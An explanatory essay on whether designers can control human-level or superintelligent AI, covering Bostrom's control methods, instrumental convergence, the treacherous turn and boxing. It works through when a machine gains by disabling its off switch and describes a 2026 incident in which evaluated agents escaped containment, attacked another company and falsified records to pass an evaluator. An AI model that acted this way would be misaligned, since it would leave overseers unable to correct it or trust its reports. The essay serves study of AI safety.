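# Can the designers of human-level or superintelligent AI keep it under control?

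## What does it mean for designers to control an advanced machine?

AI control is the study of whether and how people can direct, contain or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) that is at least as capable as they are. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers work on it, and they disagree even about what would count as success. The question hardly arises with an ordinary machine such as a crane, which does what its operator makes it do. But an AI system finds its own way to carry out a task, and a more capable system will find more ways that its designers never considered.

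*Human-level AI* means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. The usual definition of *superintelligence*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is good at nothing else. Bostrom's definition leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. The *control problem* is how to ensure that a highly capable AI acts as its designers intend and that they can correct or stop it. An AI could meet only one of these conditions. For example, it might do what its designers intended for years and then resist their first correction, or it might accept every correction but need them often.

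### Turing, Wiener and Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed the control of intelligent machines in 1951, before any existed. In "Can digital computers think?", a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he allowed that people might keep such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would come within the next thousand years. He went further in "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk from about the same time. He argued that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another, and would soon outstrip human powers. People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

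Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings in 2004, dismissed such passages as "comic-strip stuff", while Diane Proudfoot, writing in 2015, read them as gentle mockery that was partly serious. Neither passage explains how the machines would get past the switch.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), focused on the machine's purpose rather than its off switch. In a 1960 article, he warned that people who start a machine too fast for them to interfere with should be sure that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want. Even a working off switch is little help if the machine does the damage before anyone can use it.

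Five years later I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses Good's sentence as an epigraph to *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey that concludes that full control is impossible. Good's condition is circular, because people would have to rely on the machine's advice about control before they had control of the machine. Something other than that advice would have to make it docile.

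### The designer as principal, the machine as agent

Bostrom framed the question as a principal–agent problem, a concept from economics. Such a problem arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act in its interest, and the agent may have interests of its own, as when shareholders appoint managers. An AI project has two such problems. First, whoever pays for the project has to trust the programmers. Background checks, version control for the software and independent auditors are familiar remedies, but they take time and money, and a project that believes itself in a close race may skimp on them. Second, the programmers have to trust the system they are building, and Bostrom used the name "control problem" only for this second problem.

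Bostrom thought that controlling a superintelligence needed new techniques because the most natural remedy, testing the system before release, fails. An employer judges a new manager by her record, and a drug company tries its product on a few patients before selling it to millions. But a system that can plan may foresee that good behaviour during the trial will earn its release, so that behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. Bostrom added that, unlike a firm that can rewrite a contract after a bad year, the designers must have their method working before the system becomes strong enough to resist it.

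The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, made the comparison more exact. On his account, a control problem arises when, and only when, three conditions all hold: the AI and the person who switches it on have different interests; the AI would do best with more resources than that person and everyone no stronger already hold; and the AI has more power than that person. Gans also pointed out that an AI about to switch on a stronger AI would be in the same position as its human makers.

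Some writers find the comparison with employees too gloomy, because an employer cannot redesign an employee. Baumann, another of the writers in Yampolskiy's survey, argues that developers can set a machine's internal structure, its goals and its contact with the outside world, that they need only one approach that works, and that nobody is working against them. He put the chance that advanced systems will do what their operators want, in a narrow sense, at about 90 per cent on his own reasoning and about 80 per cent after allowing for people who disagreed. Everitt and Hutter, who are more cautious, concede that controlling a far more intelligent system that is trying to escape may be nearly impossible. They base their hope on the fact that designers get to choose its goals in the first place. Both arguments depend on how much power designers actually have to choose a machine's goals.

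### Four senses of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road. Under *aligned* control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that she probably wants a restroom, and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, the car doesn't wait for a command. It stops at a gym because it has determined that a workout would do her good.

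Suppose she told the car to stop because she smelled smoke. The explicit car lets her out soonest, though into traffic. The implicit car takes a few seconds longer. The aligned car wrongly infers that she wants a restroom and drives on towards one. If she did want a restroom, the order reverses, and the explicit car serves her worst. Even if the delegated car always judged her interests better than she does, she would have no way to make it stop. Yampolskiy says that in this case the AI is in control.

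A formal definition brings out the same gap. Worley, in a proposal that Yampolskiy reproduces, takes a human H, a machine A and a set X of options. Write U_H(x) for the value that H places on option x, and U_A(x) for the value that A places on it. The machine is aligned with the human over X if, for every pair x and y in X,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

The formula means that wherever the human ranks y at least as high as x, the machine does too. It does not involve orders or a switch, so a machine could satisfy it and ignore every command. A machine that was indifferent to everything would also satisfy it, since it would never rank the worse option higher. Worley's fuller statement of the problem adds that H must know enough about A to believe that A shares H's values. This addition matters to designers because alignment they cannot recognise gives them no reason to let the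 machine run.

Designers' control over a machine can conflict with its users' control. The firm that built the car may want it to refuse a passenger who orders a stop on a railway crossing, in which case the designers keep control by denying it to the passenger. Yampolskiy likewise argues that if any random user can direct an AI, its makers do not control it. He concludes that people cannot have both control and safety, because people in charge may give contradictory or malevolent orders, and putting a machine in charge takes control away from people. The four senses of control do not by themselves establish that conclusion, since the car that pulls over to the shoulder still obeys the order to stop while using some judgment about how to do it.

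The answer also depends on the machine. Yampolskiy regards a program that plays tic-tac-toe as controllable in every sense. He directs his argument at the opposite extreme, a superintelligence that rewrites and improves itself, as cryptographers study the strongest attacker. He also rejects the idea of partial safety where human extinction is a possible result. Someone could agree with him about that machine and that standard and still think that a company can keep a human-level system under implicit control nearly all the time. Whether AI can be controlled therefore depends on which machine is meant, what kind of control, who exercises it and how reliable it must be.

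### Bostrom's two families of methods

Bostrom divided the proposed methods into *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do regardless of its goals, and *motivation selection*, which shapes its goals so that nobody needs to restrain it.

| Family | Method | What the designers do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Run the AI so that it can affect the outside world only through restricted channels |
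| | Incentives | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays better than defiance |
| | Stunting | Limit its abilities or the information that reaches it |
| | Tripwires | Monitor it and shut it down automatically at signs of danger |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write out the rules or values it is to follow |
| | Domesticity | Give it aims so modest that it has no reason to interfere with much of the world |
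| | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what people would want |
| | Augmentation | Start from a mind with acceptable motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent |

The families of control methods address different parts of Gans's account. Boxing and stunting reduce the machine's power, domesticity makes it seek fewer resources, and the other forms of motivation selection try to remove the conflict of interests.

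Capability control makes a machine less useful. A perfectly isolated machine affects nothing, so nobody gains by building it, and a machine stupid enough to be safe may be too stupid to be useful. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group that went through Bostrom's book chapter by chapter, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only work temporarily, because somebody less careful can build an unrestrained system that overtakes the restrained one. This may be too pessimistic, according to the same post, since a restrained AI might still do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable position. Tripwires also depend heavily on the staff, because they achieve nothing if impatient managers make a token repair and switch the system back on.

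Incentives are the most familiar of the methods, since societies rely on them. Bostrom's example is a charitable foundation that has grown more powerful than its founder but still obeys the law because a court could fine it or close it. According to *Superintelligence 13*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks such incentives matter most. In his view, people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, without checking that they hold the same values. Incentives require someone strong enough to impose the penalty, however, and a superintelligence without rivals would face no one that strong.

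Bostrom therefore also considered a reward under the project's own control. The designers build the AI to value certain secret strings of numbers, hand these over one at a time, and destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. The first string gives the AI 99 per cent of the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. Suppose that the risk of losing the next string is below 1 per cent if the AI cooperates and at least 2 per cent if it defies the designers, and that a loss ends the supply. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent of the maximum, while defiance is worth at most 98 per cent, even if success would bring everything else the AI could want. Under these assumptions, cooperation is always the better choice, though by a thin margin. The scheme fails if the AI doubts that its operators will keep handing over strings,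 if it can take over the supply, or if the operators cannot tell good work from bad.

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are a well-known fictional example of direct specification. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. It doesn't define harm or specify how a robot should weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to a few. Bostrom doubted that anyone could write a complete set of rules and get it right the first time. *Superintelligence 14*, the reading group's next post, reasonably questions his doubt, because the failures on record come from a few people who spent little time on the problem, and a thousand researchers working for a decade might do much better. The opposing argument is that human values are fragile, so a nearly correct specification is as useless as a telephone number with one wrong digit. The extent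 to which this is true is still disputed.

With indirect normativity, designers tell the AI, roughly, to do what people would have wished after long and careful thought, instead of giving it a list of rules. This leaves the hardest intellectual work to the machine, but it may not settle conflicts between people. One commenter on *Superintelligence 14* gave the example of people who want as many children as possible and people who want an untouched environment, and saw no reason why longer reflection would reconcile them. Domesticity requires much less agreement about values, but the designers must define a "small" effect on the world so that the machine's measure matches their own. Augmentation starts from an existing mind, such as a computer emulation of a human brain, so a company that builds its AI from scratch can't use it.

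Bostrom did not rank the eight methods. He advised designers to look for combinations, such as a boxed system that also has no motive to leave the box, because separate safeguards are unlikely to fail together. This is true only to the extent that the safeguards are independent. A system able to mislead its designers about its motives might also mislead the people guarding the box.

### Trained systems

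Augmentation starts from a mind that already has motives, but the other three forms of motivation selection assume that designers can give a machine an aim and know that they have done so. This is easy with the tic-tac-toe program, because a person wrote every instruction and another person can check them. Today's leading AI systems are instead neural networks, very large sets of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Developers choose the examples, decide which outputs count as good and write a training program, which adjusts the numbers in many small steps until the outputs score well. (Turing had proposed something similar in 1950, when he suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it.) The finished system is a file of numbers with no goal written in it. An engineer who opens the file cannot tell from it whether the system gives helpful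 answers because it aims to help, because it aims at approval, or because of some habit that has so far happened to produce the same answers. Researchers are developing ways to interpret the numbers, but the networks remain largely opaque. Baumann's optimism rested on the developers' freedom to set a machine's goals, but developers directly set only the training. They infer the goals afterwards, largely from behaviour, which Bostrom thought was the least reliable evidence in a machine that can plan.

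## Why might a capable machine work against its designers' control?

The usual argument that a capable machine would resist its designers has five premises, and none assumes malice. First, designers specify or train the machine's objective imperfectly. Second, a capable machine pursues that objective in ways nobody foresaw. Third, almost any objective gives it a reason to stay in operation and gain resources, and so to resist people who would switch it off. Fourth, greater ability makes its resistance more likely to succeed. Fifth, early good behaviour is weak evidence of later good behaviour, because a machine that expects correction may comply until it is strong enough to refuse.

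Many people accept only some of these premises. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent sceptic, agrees that intelligence does not give a machine any particular goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who urged fellow AI researchers to take the argument seriously, does not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. They debated nearly every premise on a podcast in June 2020, and the Future of Life Institute published the transcript as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

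### What an objective leaves out

Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be sure of the purpose they give a machine. Russell (2014) gave a mathematical reason for this warning in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable, even though the system did exactly what they asked.

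Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a farm and a stream. The harvest is worth the square root of the water the farm gets, and the stream is worth the square root of the water left in it. The designers include only the harvest in the machine's objective, so the machine sends all 100 units to the farm. The harvest is worth 10, and the stream runs dry. If the objective had included both, the best division would have been 50 units each, for a total value of about 14.1. The machine drains the stream without hostility, because its objective gives the stream no value and even the last unit of water adds a little to the harvest, though only about 0.05. A more capable machine with the same objective might do more damage, for instance by finding a way to drain the stream in the next valley too.

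Russell qualified his claim with "often". According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, the claim is likely to be true when a system maximises or minimises something, but less obviously so when it only has to bring its variables to plausible values. If the designers had asked for a harvest of at least 7, then 49 units of water would have been enough, and the machine would have had no reason to take the rest. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a reason to doubt that modest targets are safe. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking used up nothing it valued. A modest target is therefore safer if the machine also values the resources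 it would use up.

Pinker objected that nobody builds things with a single goal. Even a car has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He thought engineers didn't need a warning against giving an untested machine one sketchy goal and control of the planet's infrastructure, because doing so was obviously moronic. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because together they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will be wrong wherever the designers forgot something. Nobody listing human concerns today would think to include the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

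Russell also told a story about Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Facebook, who had said that someone would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell offered click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see, as an example. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using it years ago and, when Russell asked why, said that it had been the incorrect objective. Russell took this as proof that competent companies do deploy wrong objectives. Facebook did notice its mistake and replace the objective, but its software had no means of preventing the change. The rest of the argument is about machines that might be able to prevent one.

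### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it needs power to play. It would copy itself to other machines. It would also try to get more space, time, energy and matter so that it could play more chess, and would have no built-in reason to care whom it hurt. Finally, it would protect its goal from being changed. To explain why, Omohundro imagined an arsonist giving a book-loving machine the goal of burning books. After the change, the machine would work against everything it used to value, so it has good reason to prevent the change beforehand.

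Drawing on the economics of rational choice, Omohundro expected machines to become more single-minded as they improved themselves. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money without ending up better off. A machine that could inspect its own workings would have a reason to remove such faults. According to a theorem that Omohundro cited, an agent without such faults behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, a consistent numerical score for outcomes. He did not think designers could prevent self-improvement by denying a machine access to its own code, because the machine would treat the barrier as a problem to solve.

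Bostrom separated two claims in this reasoning. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that such an agent would still pursue certain intermediate aims, because they would help with a wide range of final goals. Omohundro had called these aims "drives", but Bostrom found the word misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because failing to file would interfere with their other plans. Bostrom listed five such aims and qualified each.

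| Intermediate aim | Why most final goals favour it | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The agent can go on working towards its goal | A copy or a successor would pursue the same goal |
| Keeping its final goals | A later self with other goals would not serve the present ones | Others will only deal with an agent that visibly changes its goals |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | It makes better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or thinking costs more than it gains |
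| Better technology | It gets more from the same means | The technology costs more to develop and learn than it returns |
| More resources | Energy, matter and computing power serve almost any goal | Rivals already hold them, or gathering them costs too much |

These qualifications make Bostrom's version weaker than Omohundro's, and more believable. For example, he saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, since it loses little by keeping them if it never meets anyone able to exploit them. His most alarming conclusion, that a machine would gather resources without limit, applied mainly to a superintelligence that had no rivals and could expand easily. The orthogonality thesis is also only about which minds are possible, not which goals a company's training will produce, and Bostrom acknowledged that it doesn't make a chosen goal easy to install.

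### No wish to dominate

Pinker and LeCun have both objected that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In 2014 Pinker wrote that stories of rebellious machines "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence and dominance come together in humans because natural selection rewarded success in competing for resources and mates, a history that artefacts do not share. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, agreed. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) described the power-hungry machine as anthropomorphism. MIRI's concern is a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which removes people because they might interfere or use resources that it could turn into computers.

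By 2020 Pinker was also calling this version of the argument fallacious. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to serve the colony. The iPhone is a poor counterexample because it does not plan. The bee is a better one because it pursues a goal without valuing its own survival. But Bostrom had allowed for such cases, and a bee that dies to protect its colony is still dangerous to anyone who threatens the colony.

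Pinker's remark about customers is harder to answer. He said a manufacturer could program a phone to whine and disobey as its battery ran down, but "we wouldn't buy one". Companies have a strong commercial interest in machines that accept orders, so they will try to make obedience part of what the machine values. For this to work, they must also be able to tell whether they have succeeded, which is hard with a trained network, though easy with a phone.

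### The off switch in numbers

A small calculation shows how a machine could have a reason to resist shutdown without any wish to survive. Suppose that it has one task, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it keeps running, it succeeds with probability 0.9, but there is a 0.1 chance that its operators will switch it off first. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected result is

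0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If it disables the switch, at a cost of 0.02 in time and effort, its expected result is

0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88.

A machine that chooses the larger number will disable the switch. More generally, let p be the chance of success if the machine keeps running, s the chance of a shutdown, and c the amount by which disabling the switch lowers the chance of success. The machine gains from disabling the switch whenever p × s is greater than c. Here p × s is 0.09, more than four times c. If s were below about 0.022, the machine would have no reason to disable the switch.

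The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the machine has a fixed objective. It values only success at the task, so it never takes an order to stop as a sign that the task was a mistake. The second is that it places no value on obedience. If it counted tampering with the switch as a loss of more than 0.07, it would leave the switch alone. Researchers have proposed ways for designers to try to change either assumption.

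The calculation also assumes that tampering always works. Suppose the operators detect it with probability d and then switch the machine off at once. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.9 × (1 − d) − 0.02, which falls below 0.81 once d is more than about 0.078. For a clumsy machine that gets caught half the time, tampering is worth only 0.43, so it complies. A skilful machine that gets caught 1 per cent of the time disables the switch, because doing so is worth about 0.87. The two machines have the same goal, and their operators would see the same good behaviour from both until the skilful one acted.

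### The treacherous turn

Bostrom called this change in behaviour the *treacherous turn*. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, illustrates it with a story about sensible people. In the story, driverless vehicles and military robots have had fewer accidents over the years as they became more intelligent, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a more general system and test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, where it cooperates more as they make it more intelligent. Relying on the years-long trend, they let it out. But the trend came from machines that were too weak to gain anything by defecting.

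A machine may turn against its designers without having planned to from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by giving useful answers, being pleasant and earning money. Later it becomes capable enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is still too weak to carry this out, it may hide the idea. Bostrom also describes a machine that accepts being shut down because it expects its makers to give its successor a similar goal. It might even malfunction in an interesting way, so that the engineers who study the failure trust their next design too much.

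Designers can still learn something from tests, because a deceptive system has to keep up the act and may sometimes slip. Suppose they think a system is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and that a deceptive one would have a 20 per cent chance of giving itself away in any one test. If the system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is deceptive falls from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. If a deceptive system would have only a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away in each test, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. How much the designers can learn from good behaviour therefore depends on how skilful a deceiver the system would be, which they would have to estimate from the same behaviour.

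Pinker's answer to most of the scenarios was to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell favoured testing but expected it to provide little assurance. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetic problems and still missed a fault in the circuitry. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, would have found the fault. But a powerful AI acts on the world, so a test would have to cover every way it might use the world to reach its objective. Russell still thought that people would probably get some early warnings and would respond with strong restrictions if they could not fix the problem. In Bostrom's scenario, by contrast, the researchers get no warnings that they recognise.

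### Would it understand what people meant?

Another objection is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would surely know that its designers did not want electrodes in anyone's brain. Pinker argued similarly that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent". In his view, intelligence includes taking account of many considerations at once.

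Russell replied that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as people would wish. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A machine with that skill could fully understand the sponsor's wishes and still have a goal that conflicts with them. It would need to understand those wishes to know that it should hide its plan.

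A moral version of the objection is that perhaps any mind that reasoned well enough would see what is right and act on it. Bostrom tried to answer this objection without settling whether moral truths exist. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man would rather plan agony for a Tuesday than a mild ache for a Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever ability makes moral truths persuasive but have every ability it needs to carry out a plan. Bostrom's reply shows that an intelligent and immoral machine is possible, but leaves open how likely one is.

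The objection is more useful as advice to designers. If a machine understands what people mean, designers can try to train it to act on that understanding. Language models now interpret most everyday requests sensibly without a complete specification, so the examples with one crudely worded goal are less realistic than they seemed in 2014. But designers still have to give the machine the goal of doing what people meant, and training rewards only behavior that scores well.

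### Only a tool?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in 2014 that AI is a tool, not a threat. He thought people were reading too much into recent successes. In "Mistaking Performance for Competence", a short text quoted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, he discussed a program that could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The program did this far better than specialists would have predicted, but it lacked the broad knowledge of babies that a person who can name the toy has. If Brooks is right, the argument fails at the premise that a capable machine pursues an objective, because a tool has no objective and only does a job that someone else has chosen.

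Pinker drew a similar distinction between tools that solve specific problems and a "generic goal-driven system", and he advised against giving the latter any power. His advice would work if everyone followed it, but MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that the leading AI companies intend to build general systems. A system that can carry out long projects must choose intermediate steps for itself. A tool can also cause large effects that its owners did not intend. Russell's example was the software that selects what people see on social media. It has no concept of human beings, yet in his view it has learned to manipulate billions of them because manipulation improves its score.

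In *The Myth Of AI*, which opened an online exchange in 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier questioned whether a machine's intelligence mattered at all. He imagined a swarm of cheap killer drones and argued that the drones would be the problem whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI launched them. MIRI answered that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their limbs. Lanier was right that a machine can do only as much harm as its connections to the world allow, and restricting those connections is a form of capability control. But a more intelligent controller may find more uses for the same connections. MIRI recalled that automated trading software, which had no weapons, nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital before anyone could react.

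Pinker also doubted that greater ability would let a machine succeed. He complained that many discussions of superintelligence would read the same if the word were replaced with "magic". He argued that people react unpredictably, and that a machine would have to run experiments to learn about the physical world, which take time however fast it computes. The complexity that prevents designers from foreseeing a machine's every failure would also prevent the machine from foreseeing every move against it. Russell conceded part of this. He called it complete nonsense that a system could predict someone's life a century ahead, but said a machine would only need to make better decisions than its opponents. Programs had already done that in Go, where every piece is visible and the rules are known. He regarded the hidden facts and unknown rules of real life as research problems that people might solve.

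Russell also borrowed an argument from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who suggested viewing the fossil fuel industry as if it were an AI. Its parts are people, but together they maximise something like profit, and people who saw the harm a century ago could not stop it. Pinker explained this more simply, saying that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. The two explanations overlap, because damage that nobody has to pay for is left out of the objective. But the industry has millions of willing customers, unlike the imagined machine, so its success is not good evidence that a machine could prevail against nearly everyone.

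### The positions now and the recent evidence

MIRI now holds the most pessimistic position. *The Problem*, last revised in December 2025, states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues, much like the argument above, that such a system would very probably have goals, that the goals would very probably be wrong, and that a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI adds that AI is unlikely to stay near the human level for long. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, passed every human player in three days, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many processors. But a program can practise Go without people to judge it because every game has a clear winner, and it can't do the same in politics or most science. MIRI still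 thinks governments could prevent extinction with a sufficiently aggressive response.

Other pessimists are less certain. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years and separately, in April 2024, put the existential threat above 50 per cent. Pinker ended the 2020 conversation by endorsing ordinary safety work and rejecting the word "existential" as unhelpful. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He had complained that digital assistants listed McDonald's restaurants when asked for fast food restaurants other than McDonald's, and Russell agreed with him that deep learning would stall without other ideas. Current language models handle such requests easily. Pinker's point about where the wish to dominate comes from still stands, because it does not depend on those limitations.

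An incident in July 2026 partly tested the premises. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, reported that OpenAI had unintentionally set tasks with no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and hundreds joined the attack.

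The incident supports the premise about imperfect objectives, since the agents pursued success in the evaluation by means their designers had never intended. It also supports instrumental convergence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group, although no task called for it. They showed much less interest in self-preservation. Like Pinker's bee, which dies for its colony, some gave up their own working environments to pass information to others, and this made the group more effective. The case also counts against the hope that understanding leads to compliance, since the agents expected an automated evaluator to reject certain solutions and falsified records of their work to get past it.

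The evidence for the treacherous turn is weaker. The agents concealed things, but they did not wait until nobody could stop them, and OpenAI contained them after discovering what they had done. Impossible tasks may also bring out behaviour that is rare in ordinary work. The incident cannot rule out a deceiver as patient as Bostrom's, because such a system would not appear in this kind of record. It does show that some trained systems give the kind of warnings Russell expected while people can still act on them.

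## Can an advanced machine be kept isolated from the world?

The test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped was a form of *containment*, which Bostrom called boxing. Containment appeals to designers who doubt that they can choose a machine's goals, because a secure box limits the damage the machine can do, whatever its goals are.

The operators of a contained machine can restrict five things. They can keep its computer off every network and limit the hardware it controls, for instance by giving it no robots or laboratory equipment. They can choose its inputs, for example so that it learns chemistry but nothing about the people who run it, and limit its outputs to a short text, a number, or a yes or no. They can also decide which people see those outputs and how much authority those people have. This last restriction is the hardest to engineer, because an answer is useful only if someone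 eventually acts on it.

Suppose a drug company wants an AI to find a new antibiotic. An AI that does the whole job has to order chemicals, run experiments and write to suppliers, so the company must connect it to many outside systems. An *oracle*, an AI built only to answer questions, doesn't need these connections. It names a molecule, and chemists decide whether to make it. The company can cut the oracle off from every network and still get much of what it wanted, so an oracle is the easiest kind of AI to contain. If a containment method fails for an oracle, it will probably also fail for an AI that needs access to the outside world to do its work.

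In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell recommended that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, they should build an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, rather than a general-purpose agent. The oracle would have no internet access, and its answers would be tightly constrained. He also warned that an oracle could have reasons to escape its isolation. More computing power would improve its answers, and control over the questions would let it choose easier ones. Instrumental convergence therefore applies even to an oracle, if its goal is to answer questions well.

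### Time to think

The engineer Eric Drexler accepted that superhuman machines would threaten people's position, but he thought rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use the machines' results safely. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked at home, with only limited contact with masters who thought a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, such prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

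At that ratio, one day for the keepers is a million days for the machine, or about 2,740 years. A keeper's ten-minute break gives the machine 19 years to consider what to say next.

The comparison leaves out two advantages the keepers have. First, speed gives the machine more time to think but no new information. If the keepers send in a thousand words a day, the machine can study them for 2,740 years, but to learn more it would need experiments, as Pinker pointed out. Second, the keepers control the processor. They can pause the machine as soon as it answers and keep it paused while they spend a month on the answer. Vinge's prisoner has years to plan only because his masters leave him running. Pausing doesn't remove the problem, though, because a machine that needs one minute to work out an answer still gets nearly two years of thought.

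Vinge called a mind of this kind, human in quality but very fast, "weakly superhuman", and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He was more concerned about "strong superhumanity", which he admitted was hard to describe. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. If he is right, pausing a strongly superhuman machine might not help, because its keepers could study an answer for as long as they liked and still not understand it.

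### The leakproof box

Chalmers's philosophical paper *The Singularity* (2010) examined a more ambitious box, which he had described in a talk the year before. Designers would create the machine inside a simulated world and let it develop there, instead of locking a finished machine in a room. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he thought the most likely way to build such a machine was simulated evolution, which needs an artificial world anyway. He considered direct programming really hard and learning still hard, and he thought that copying a human brain could not be extended far enough. People would create and monitor the simulated world, and there would be "no red pills", an allusion to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill shows the hero that his world is a simulation.

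A leakproof box has to block information in both directions. Blocking what comes in keeps the machine from studying its keepers, and it may not even know that it has any, while blocking what goes out keeps it from influencing them. But people can't observe the machine without letting some information out, and what they see may affect what they do. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly manage it. He still saw a point in watching less capable systems in such a world before deciding whether to let them out.

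Keeping information about the world from a machine has become harder since then. Developers now train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including psychology textbooks, computer manuals and essays about containing AI. A model therefore knows a good deal about the people containing it before anyone asks it a question. Developers could train a model on censored text instead, but this would probably make it less useful.

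### Safeguards for an oracle

Two papers from 2012 tried to turn the idea into a working procedure. In "Leakproofing the Singularity", Yampolskiy started from a computer security problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson had posed in 1973, which was how to stop a program that handles someone's private data from passing it to anyone else. Lampson found that blocking the obvious routes was not enough, because a program can also signal through features that nobody designed for communication, such as how long it takes to finish. Security engineers call such a route a covert channel. Yampolskiy applied the problem to an AI, which might look for covert channels itself.

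Yampolskiy's protocol limits what goes into the machine as well as what comes out. The keepers ask only "safe questions", which people could in principle have answered without the machine, and the machine chooses between answers that people have already worked out. The keepers then return it to its original state. Yampolskiy claimed only that such a procedure might delay the harm a superintelligence could do while people benefited from its answers.

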